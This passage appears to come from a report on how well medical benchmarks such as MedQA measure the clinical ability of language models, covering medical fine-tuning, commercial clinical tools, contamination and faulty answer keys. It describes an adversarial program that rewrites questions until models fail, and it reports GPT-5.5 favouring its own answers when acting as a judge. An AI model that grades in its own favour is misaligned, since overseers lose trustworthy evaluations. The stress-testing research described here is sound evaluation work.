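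Medical training might also give developers a better starting point for fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the training questions for each task, using low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones. On knowledge questions, the medical models now won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. On MedQA, that would be about 20 more correct answers. On clinical notes, the medical models won five of 75 comparisons, lost two and tied the other 68.

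So continued medical pretraining did help, but only slightly, and more with exams than with notes. Models based on Llama 3 also improved less often than most of those based on Llama 2, perhaps because the newer base already contained more medical knowledge. The study doesn't cover full fine-tuning, which might give a different result, or long written answers, which improved a lot in Med-PaLM.

### MedGemma reports larger gains

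Google's MedGemma, which is based on the general model Gemma 3, is a stronger case for medical training. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google added no medical text during pretraining, because Gemma 3's original training data was already broad and large. The text training came afterwards, in two stages:

- In **distillation**, a larger model answers medical questions, and MedGemma learns to match the probabilities that the larger model gives to each token.
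- In **reinforcement learning**, MedGemma writes its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a high reward more likely.

Both stages used the training questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and several other sets. Distillation also used 200,000 questions that the larger model had generated.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 74.9% | 87.7% |
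| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 74.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark | 43.6% | 39.1% | 67.5% | 60.2% |

The MedQA gains of 13.7 and 12.8 points are much too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is less strict than the one by Jeong and colleagues. Google labelled the larger MedGemma's exam scores "with test-time scaling", meaning the model used extra computation when answering, but put no such label on Gemma 3's scores. Google also tuned the prompts for the MedGemma models by hand, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), and neither report describes similar tuning for Gemma 3. MedGemma also learned from a larger model's answers to exam questions, so some of its gain may come from copying a better model.

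MedXpertQA is a better check because Google used none of its questions in training. The smaller model gained only 2.6 points on it, but the larger one gained 10.0, so MedGemma must have learned more than the habits of MedQA's question writers.

The score on MMLU-Pro, the general benchmark in the last row, is 7.3 points lower after medical training. That is about 880 fewer right answers out of 12,032 questions, though Google describes the losses as minor.

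On clinical notes, the result resembles what Jeong and colleagues found. EHRNoteQA is a set of questions about patients' hospital records. The 27-billion-weight MedGemma beat Gemma 3 by 12.8 points on MedQA, but on EHRNoteQA it scored 90.7% to Gemma 3's 90.3%. That is a difference of four right answers out of 962, well within the margin of error.

Reinforcement learning helped much more when Google trained MedGemma on a specific task. EHRQA is a set of questions about structured patient records, such as lists of conditions and medications. Training on 10,437 of them raised the larger model's score from 86.3% to 93.6%, cutting its errors by about half. The comparison is clean because it uses the same model before and after training. But the test covers only 19 computer-generated patients and uses the same 42 question types as the training set, so the gain may not carry over to real records.

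### Where specialised training is worthwhile

MedGemma 1.5, released in 2026, has 4 billion weights and scores 69.1% on MedQA. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of about the same size, scores 76.8%. Qwen also leads on EHRNoteQA, by 90.6% to 80.4%. A developer choosing a small model for text tasks might therefore gain more from a better general model than from medical training.

Medical images are different:

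| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 70.0% | 41.8% | 59.1% |
| Eye disease in diabetes | 76.8% | 41.9% | 63.4% |
| MRI scans | 64.7% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Skin conditions | 73.5% | 68.0% | 84.0% |

On three of these four tests, the small medical model beats Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's large general models. A plausible reason is that the web is full of medical text but has far fewer labelled scans. Google trained MedGemma on large private collections, including more than 32 million image patches from tissue samples, so medical training gave the model data that its base model lacked.

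Some of the lead may come from testing on images like those used in training. For training, Google used about 199,000 retinal images from the same screening programme as the test images. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that Google kept out of training, MedGemma 1.5 still clearly beat Qwen (48.2 to 33.5 on a 100-point scale), but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 51.2.

The lead over general models may not last. On the retina test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.7% in the 2025 report and Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.4% in the 2026 report, although Google also changed some of the prompts. Training on medical images also doesn't guarantee a gain. Jeong and colleagues tested two older medical image models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo. With three solved examples in the prompt, these models outperformed the general models they were built on in only one of 16 comparisons.

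Google also recommends MedGemma to developers who need low costs, a model that never changes, or one that runs offline. A hospital that can't send patient records to another company could run it on its own computers. Other small open models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen, have the same advantages. A hospital with these needs therefore has reason to prefer a medical model only if it is also better at the hospital's task, which seems most likely for images or after further training on the hospital's own data.

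### General models against commercial clinical tools

Many doctors use products that combine a language model with a search of medical literature. One is OpenEvidence, whose maker estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. Another is Expert AI, from the long-established medical reference UpToDate. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They compared the two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in three stages.

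The first stage used 500 MedQA questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4%, compared with 95% to 96% for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o1-preview in other studies. All four are general models. With only 500 questions, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the other three is uncertain. MedGemma, a medically trained model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7%, almost ten points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it is also much smaller.

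The second stage used items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria. The general models won again, but the marking may have favoured them. In the version first submitted to the journal, one OpenAI model marked the answers and another did best. One referee objected to this "epistemic circularity" in comments published in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The researchers then replaced the single marker with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These are the three general models the study tested, so the panel may still have favoured answers like its own.

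The third stage, which the researchers added in response to the same referee, is the most informative. They took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians scored each answer.

| System | Average score |
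|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical tools. The free summary at the top of Google's search results scored about as well as the clinical tools. But the study found no significant difference in how often the systems gave harmful or made-up content, so the general models' higher scores are not evidence that their answers are safer.

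Part of OpenEvidence's deficit was in clarity, where it averaged 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them. The researchers also had to use the clinical tools through a web browser, while they sent questions to the general models directly. Hidden website settings, such as length limits, might have affected the clinical tools' answers.

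### The vendors' reply and a study with the opposite result

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that both vendors rejected the findings. UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample, couldn't be reproduced and lacked a rigorous clinical standard. The researchers had published their rating scheme but only some of the 100 questions. OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, arguing that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training. That is a reasonable objection to the first two stages of the study but not to the third.

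OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Other physicians in the matching specialty saw two answers side by side, without the names of the systems, and chose the better one on five criteria. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

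| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

GPT-5.5's poor result may be partly due to answer length. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length can't explain why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

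The researchers are independent of OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin.

Physicians also took a median of only 127 seconds to read two answers and compare them on five points, which leaves little time to check facts. OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, which the physicians judged in the main analysis without seeing the citations. They may have relied on guidelines and studies named in the answers, or on how authoritative the answers sounded.

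Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which clearly beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. The source of the questions could be one reason. Each study took its questions from the kind of product that then won, and doctors may ask a general chatbot different things from a literature tool. This is probably not the only reason, because OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on accuracy on HealthBench questions in the study by Feng and colleagues. The methods also differed, with one study scoring each answer separately and the other asking for a preference between two.

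Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers. The models' top choice mostly matched the physicians', but their order for the other systems did not, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three models' combined ranking had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.067). This is a further reason to give little weight to the HealthBench stage of the *Nature Medicine* study.

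Neither study isolates the effect of medical training, because the clinical tools also search the literature and format their answers for doctors. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, was not involved in the *Nature Medicine* study. He told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and asks a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases.

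## How much of a high score is leakage, faulty answer keys or exam technique?

OpenEvidence's complaint that the general models had probably been trained on the test questions could apply to any MedQA score. The questions have been public since 2020, and developers train their models on much of the public web. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly reflects memory of the test.

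Errors in the answer key can also distort a score, because a model loses a mark for giving the medically correct answer and gains one for choosing the wrong answer in the key. Multiple-choice questions may also contain clues that let a good test-taker choose the right option without knowing the subject.

### Searching the training data for test questions

Singhal and colleagues at Google checked Med-PaLM 2's test questions for leakage by searching for each one in the text used to train PaLM 2, the base model. They counted a question as overlapping if a training document contained the whole question or at least 512 consecutive characters of it. They left out the answer options because websites order and format them differently, so including them would have made the search miss many copies.

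| Test set | Overlapping questions | Score on overlapping questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| MMLU college medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 91.5% | 78.6% |

Med-PaLM 2 did better on the overlapping questions in six of the nine test sets, but only the MedMCQA difference (4.6 points before rounding) was statistically significant. The 12.9-point difference in college medicine was not quite significant.

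These leaks can't have raised the overall scores by much. If leakage caused the whole 4.6-point difference on MedMCQA, it added $0.214 \times 4.6$, or about 1 point, to the total. On MedQA, the model got 11 of the 12 overlapping questions right, which would account for only 0.9 points even if it had remembered all 11 answers. The true effect could be smaller, since questions that many websites copy may be easier than average.

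Question length probably explains much of the gap between MedQA's 0.9% overlap and MedMCQA's 21.4%. A match on MedMCQA often requires only one short sentence, while one changed word in the middle of a long MedQA case can prevent a 512-character match. Lowering the threshold to 120 characters raised the MedQA overlap to 11.15%, or about 142 questions. Some of those matches may be false alarms, because case descriptions share stock phrases about blood pressure and pulse. The score differences stayed about the same, and again only one was significant.

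The search would miss a paraphrase or a translation at any threshold. For example, a study guide might contain the line "This antiviral also eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease: amantadine", which gives away the answer to the Parkinson's question from MedQA but shares no long string of characters with it. The search also counts a copied question without its answer as overlap, even though such a copy gives little away. Singhal and colleagues could not reliably separate copies with answers from copies without them. They note that a search restricted to copies with answers would find less overlap but perhaps a larger difference in scores.

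Paraphrases also make it unclear what should count as a leak. The line in the study guide is a medical fact, and a student who learned it there would deserve the mark. The only problem is that a model may have learned the facts exam writers like to ask about much better than it has learned the rest of medicine.

The search covers only one model from 2023. Outsiders can't repeat it on GPT-5 or Gemini, because only the developers have the training text. The training text of newer models may also contain more copies of the questions, which have been circulating for longer.

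### Exams that are too new to have leaked

Another way to check for memorisation is to use an exam held after the model's training data ended. The Japanese licensing exam of February 2024 was such a test for o1-preview. Nori and colleagues dropped questions that had images or more than one correct answer and gave the model the other 275 in Japanese. It scored 98.2%, while human candidates typically need about 80% to pass.

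If o1-preview's 96.0% on MedQA came mainly from remembered questions, it should have done much worse on the new Japanese exam. It didn't, so pure memorisation is very unlikely. But leakage could still have added a few points to the MedQA score, because the Japanese exam may be easier. GPT-4o scored 92.7% on the Japanese exam and 84.4% on MedQA.

The real Japanese exam also has a safety rule that Nori and colleagues did not apply. A candidate who picks four or more forbidden options fails, whatever their total score. At 98.2%, o1-preview made only five mistakes, but the score doesn't show whether any of them involved forbidden options.

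Researchers can also write new questions for every test. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can generate new questions. A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when it was trained, but each new question needs an answer key that someone has to check.

### Errors in the answer key

Even expert-written answer keys contain doubtful answers. Singhal and colleagues think label noise explains most of the PubMedQA questions that strong models still get wrong, because a single human rater agrees with the key only 78.0% of the time. Med-PaLM 2's best score is slightly higher than that, but the model may only be better than a person at predicting the labellers' choices, rather than at reading research abstracts.

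MedQA has doubtful items too. The *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, includes an example question about a 71-year-old woman who has been tired for eight months. Her level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme from the liver and bones, is 100 units per litre, and the test-taker must choose the most helpful further test. The keyed answer is gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, which shows whether a raised alkaline phosphatase comes from the liver.

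That answer makes sense only if 100 is too high. The question gives no normal range, and many laboratories would report 100 as normal. One model did read it as normal, suspected a lack of vitamin D and got no mark. (Vals AI had added a racial stereotype to the question, which also influenced the reply.)

A small share of such items matters a great deal near the top of the scale. Scores of 96.0% and 97.4% differ by about 18 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Suppose that 5% of the questions, or about 64, were faulty. The best score that a flawless doctor could expect would then depend on the kind of fault:

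- If the key is simply wrong on all 64, the doctor misses all of them and scores 95.0%.
- If each of the 64 has two equally good answers, the doctor matches the key on about half and scores 97.5%.

A model that scores 97.4% disagrees with the answer key on about 33 questions. If 64 of the key's answers (5%) were wrong, the model would have to agree with at least 31 of them. It might have memorized the key or learned the same outdated facts as the question writers. In that case, a model whose score rose from 96.0% to 97.4% could even have become slightly less medically accurate. The 5% is only an assumption, but a much lower rate would still matter. At 1.4%, the number of faulty questions would equal the gap between the two scores.

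### What saturation does to rankings

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models for this reason. On its final leaderboard, from April 2026, the top ten models scored between 95.88% and 96.52%. Vals AI used 2,000 questions, so first and tenth place are about 13 questions apart, which is less than the sampling error on any one of the scores.

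| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o1 | 96.52% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 96.38% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.37% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 96.32% |
| 7 | GPT-5 Mini | 96.06% |
| 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.41% |
| 19 | GPT-5.2 | 94.13% |

The oldest of these models, o1, is in first place, and GPT-5.2 is 15 places below GPT-5. GPT-5 Mini scores within half a point of o1 at one sixtieth of its price per input token. The test has almost no room left to show an improvement, so these results don't mean that medical ability stopped improving after o1.

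Who runs the test can also affect a score more than which model is tested. o1-preview scored 96.0% when Nori and colleagues tested it and 93.0% when Vals AI did. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% in the NYU Langone study and 96.4% on the leaderboard. Both differences are larger than the gap between first and tenth place.

Part of this is due to which questions Vals AI uses. MedQA's standard test set has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 of Vals AI's 2,000 must come from the training or development portions. Models such as MedGemma, whose developers used the training portion, would have an advantage on this leaderboard.

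MedQA can still separate weaker models. GPT-4o scores 88.2% on the leaderboard and GPT-4o Mini 72.4%, a gap far too large to be explained by chance or a few wrong answer keys. Harder questions may help separate the strongest models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.4% of the easy Japanese exam questions correctly but 93.2% of the difficult ones. But a question with a wrong key also looks difficult, so the hardest questions need the most careful checking.

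### Replacing the correct option

Researchers test how much exam technique contributes to a score by changing the form of a question while trying to keep its medical content the same. A model that has learned the medicine should still answer correctly, but one that relies on familiar wording or clues in the options should do worse.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the Parkinson's question, this would remove amantadine, and the model would have to reject levodopa, acyclovir and ribavirin. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of these questions with a chain-of-thought prompt.

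| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.7% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The altered question is harder than the original for anyone with incomplete knowledge, including people. A test-taker who half remembers that amantadine is an antiviral may recognise it in the original list, but in the altered version they have to recall the drug unaided or be sure enough about the other three options to reject them all. Bedi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that a model which truly reasons should score the same on both versions because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. Nobody gave the altered version to doctors, so we can't tell whether a drop of 9 or even 38 points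 is unusual.

In the 32 discarded questions, about a third of the sample, the clinician could not confirm that every remaining option was wrong. Exam questions usually ask for the best or most likely answer, so once that option is removed, the next best may become acceptable. Models learn from many exam questions that one of the listed options is always good enough, and relying on this lowers their scores on the altered version.

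Still, recognition is less useful in a clinic than in an exam, because doctors aren't given four options to choose from. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. This is consistent with reasoning models checking each option more carefully, although two models and 68 questions are limited evidence.

### Seven versions of each question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, tested whether a model keeps giving the right answer across seven versions of a question:

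1. the original
2. the correct option always in position D
3. options without letters
4. options with Roman numerals
5. an instruction to pick the three wrong options
6. "None of the provided options" in place of the correct one
7. no options at all, so that the model writes its own answer

They used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the medical topics of MMLU. For the strictest score, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers all seven versions correctly:

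$$\text{ReAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i1} \times c_{i2} \times \cdots \times c_{i7},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the model gets version $j$ of question $i$ right and 0 if not. A second score, ReCon, counts the questions on which all seven answers agree, whether right or wrong. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Average accuracy | All seven right | All seven the same |
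|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Some of the fall from 84.4% to 58.0% comes from requiring GPT-5-mini to answer all seven versions of a question correctly. If its errors fell at random across the versions, it would get all seven right on only $0.844^7$, or about 31%, of the questions. It managed 58.0% because its errors cluster on certain questions, as they would for a person who knows some topics and not others. ReAcc also can't exceed the score on the hardest version. For models of every size, that was the one with "None of the provided options", the same change that Bedi and colleagues made.

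Some models would also change their answers if they were asked the identical question seven times. ChatGPT changed its answer on a fifth of official sample items when Yaneva and colleagues asked each one three times. In the ReMedQA study, each model answered each version only once, so we can't separate the effect of the wording from this ordinary variation. Cocchieri and colleagues also limited the length of the reasoning models' reasoning, and note that this may underestimate those models' performance.

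Medical tuning did not reliably help. MedGemma 4B had a higher average accuracy than Gemma 3 4B, but there were fewer questions that it got right in all seven versions. Google's tuning seems to have made the model better at the usual exam format without making its answers more stable. MediPhi, a medical version of Phi-3.5-mini, also did worse than its base model (11.6% compared with 14.8%), but a Med42 model did better than Llama 3 8B (12.9% compared with 8.9%).

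### Answering without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues then hid the question and showed three of the better models only the four options. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically scored 40% to 50%, when guessing would give 25%.

The correct answer can sometimes be found from the options alone. It may be longer or more precise than the others, or share something with each of them. Someone who sees amantadine beside acyclovir, ribavirin and levodopa might guess that the question is about an antiviral that treats Parkinson's, since amantadine is the only drug that fits both groups. A model might also recognise the set of options from its training data and recall the question, in which case the result reflects contamination as well as technique.

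The result shows that the format helps a model more than the usual 25% baseline accounts for, especially on questions where the model is unsure. It doesn't mean that 40 to 50 points of a normal MedQA score come from such clues, because a model may well know the medicine behind many of the questions it could also have guessed.

### An opponent that rewrites the question until the model fails

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reported that 94% of correct MedQA answers became wrong under attack. The journal version, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), gives the same figure.

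The researchers first changed one instruction, telling the models that more than one option could be correct, although each question still had a single answer. The median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, while the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%.

For each model, they then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and let an attacking program, itself based on a language model, alter them. The program had six tools:

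- replace the correct option with "None of the options are correct"
- reverse the question, so that it asks what is *not* the best treatment
- add more plausible wrong options
- insert irrelevant sentences into the case
- add a misleading cue, such as the opinion of an authority
- change a vital sign or test result to an impossible value

The program could use the model's earlier answers to choose, combine or escalate these changes over up to five rounds. It counted as successful once the model gave a wrong answer. The median success rate was 94%, and o4-mini, the most resistant model, failed on 69% of its questions.

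So the 94% is the share of questions on which at least one of several chosen attacks worked. An attack with success rate $q$ per round succeeds within $r$ rounds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^r,$$

if the rounds are independent. With $q = 60\%$ and three rounds, this comes to 94%. Most models did fail within three rounds, and reversing the question had an average success rate of 60% on its own. Random variation adds to the total as well. A model that slips on 5% of its attempts for no particular reason would fail at least once in three tries on 14% of questions.

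Some of the alterations also seem unfair as tests of medical knowledge. A reversed question may have several right answers, and a model given an impossible blood pressure has no clear way to respond if the exam still demands a treatment. Pan and colleagues class question reversal as a low-plausibility test, unlike realistic threats such as typing errors in a patient's record, but they argue that failing it still shows reliance on something like memorisation. That doesn't follow, because a model could understand the medicine and still misread a negative or trust a misleading remark.

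The second part of their study is harder to dismiss. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench and the six models that did best on them. The attacking program altered each case to make a model fail a marking criterion the model had previously met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department. It could only insert distracting text, misleading cues or impossible values, not logic puzzles about answer options. It still succeeded in 76% of cases on average. Doctors did not answer the altered cases either, but a clinician shouldn't drop correct emergency advice because of an irrelevant sentence.

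The method rewrites a case repeatedly until the model fails, which real patients don't do, so neither percentage predicts an error rate in practice. It is better suited to finding weaknesses before release than to measuring how often they will cause problems.

Vals AI tried a milder version with one change per question. It had GPT-4o add stereotypes about one of five racial groups to its 2,000 MedQA questions. o1, which ranked first on the unaltered questions, was among the models most clearly affected. Its scores and those of Llama 3.1 70B fell significantly for all five groups. But some of the added statements, such as a suspicion of drug use, might reasonably influence a doctor too, and Vals AI says it would need more testing to show definite bias.

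### Taking away the image

Unlike MedQA, some benchmarks ask about X-rays, skin photographs and tissue samples. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked whether models use the images by giving six models multiple-choice questions with and without them. The questions came from two sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA.

| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
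|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

A model can legitimately score well without the image if the written case contains enough information for a diagnosis. JAMA scores in particular are a poor measure of a model's ability to read images. The researchers therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, many of which asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, guessing would give 35 right answers (20%). Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 each got 66 right (37.7%). GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

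Two further changes suggest that the extra right answers came from the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. The correct answer was still there, so the original wrong options must have been helping the model. It may have seen the set of options before, or worked out which one the others resembled. When the researchers replaced only one wrong option with "Unknown", scores rose by 5 to 8 points. The models apparently ruled out "Unknown", even though it was the honest answer. Eliminating one of five options raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 20% to 25%, which is about the gain they saw.

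When the image was present, replacing all the wrong options raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the replacements were easy to rule out. Shuffling the options with the image present did not hurt most models either, and GPT-5 scored 70.9% afterwards. Shuffling caused clear drops, of 4 to 6 points, only when the image was missing, although Gu and colleagues write that leading models "flip answers under trivial prompt changes".

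In the most demanding test, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that didn't use the picture would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 responded to the new picture about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new pictures may also have been harder to read.

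### Trick questions with a human comparison

Most of these studies lack a human score on the altered questions, but Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 new questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In another, someone has measured a patient's blood pressure on an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

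On questions that researchers designed to mislead language models, five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1, which later topped the MedQA leaderboard, scored 48%. The differences are statistically significant, so this is reasonable evidence that physicians handle such questions better. But questions that targeted human weaknesses, such as forgetting rare drug interactions, might well give the opposite result.

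The physicians' average of 66% also shows that the questions are hard, although at least two of three doctors had judged each one reasonable for a new medical graduate. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the other 80, while DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 50% on both groups. The model and the doctors evidently did badly on different questions, so a doctor's experience of which cases are easy may be a poor guide to when the model will be right.

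The age of the models limits how far these results apply today. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the very beginning of 2025, and the newest models in any of the option-changing, adversarial or image tests are GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, from August 2025. Gu and colleagues found that scores under their stress tests rose modestly from one generation to the next, so the best models of late 2026 may lose fewer points than these studies report.

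## Do benchmark scores predict performance on clinical tasks?

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to suggest diagnoses to its doctors. One scores 90% on MedQA and the other 80%, and neither saw the questions in training. The hospital would like to conclude that the first model will diagnose its patients better. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on MedQA's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is used to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as depression that they can't measure directly.

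Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply the idea to medicine. They reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from exam questions. Psychologists traditionally look for three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. For MedQA to measure diagnostic skill, all of the following would have to be true:

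- **Criterion validity:** scores predict an outcome outside the test. Models with higher MedQA scores would diagnose more real patients correctly.
- **Content validity:** the questions represent the whole ability. MedQA would cover the patients, diseases and decisions that make up diagnostic work, in roughly realistic proportions.
- **Construct validity in the narrow sense:** differences in score come from differences in the ability itself. MedQA scores would agree closely with other tests of diagnosis, and less closely with tests of unrelated skills such as arithmetic.

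Most psychologists now treat all three as evidence for construct validity in a broad sense. On this view, researchers validate a particular interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. A MedQA score could then be good evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence of diagnostic skill.

### MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic medical centre:

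1. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They translated it into the standard codes for drugs and diagnoses.
3. They found ten doctors' notes in which that drug or diagnosis appeared under "Assessment and Plan".
4. They tested whether the model could reach the doctor's decision from the note, without a list of options.

The Parkinson's question, for example, would lead to ten patients whose doctors had written amantadine into the plan. The main measure was

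$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the record} \mid \text{correct on MedQA}),$$

which would be close to 1 if a right exam answer guaranteed a right decision. Alaa and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on the records, and concluded that MedQA predicts clinical performance poorly.

Their figures allow a more telling comparison. Let $m$ be a model's MedQA score, $r$ its accuracy on the records, and $\beta$ its accuracy on records matched to questions that it got *wrong*. Then

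$$r = m\alpha + (1-m)\beta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{r - m\alpha}{1-m}.$$

| Model | MedQA ($m$) | Records ($r$) | Records, MedQA answer right ($\alpha$) | Records, MedQA answer wrong ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
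| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

(The last column follows from the other three, so rounding could shift it by a few points. It also assumes that the MedQA scores cover the same questions as the matched records.)

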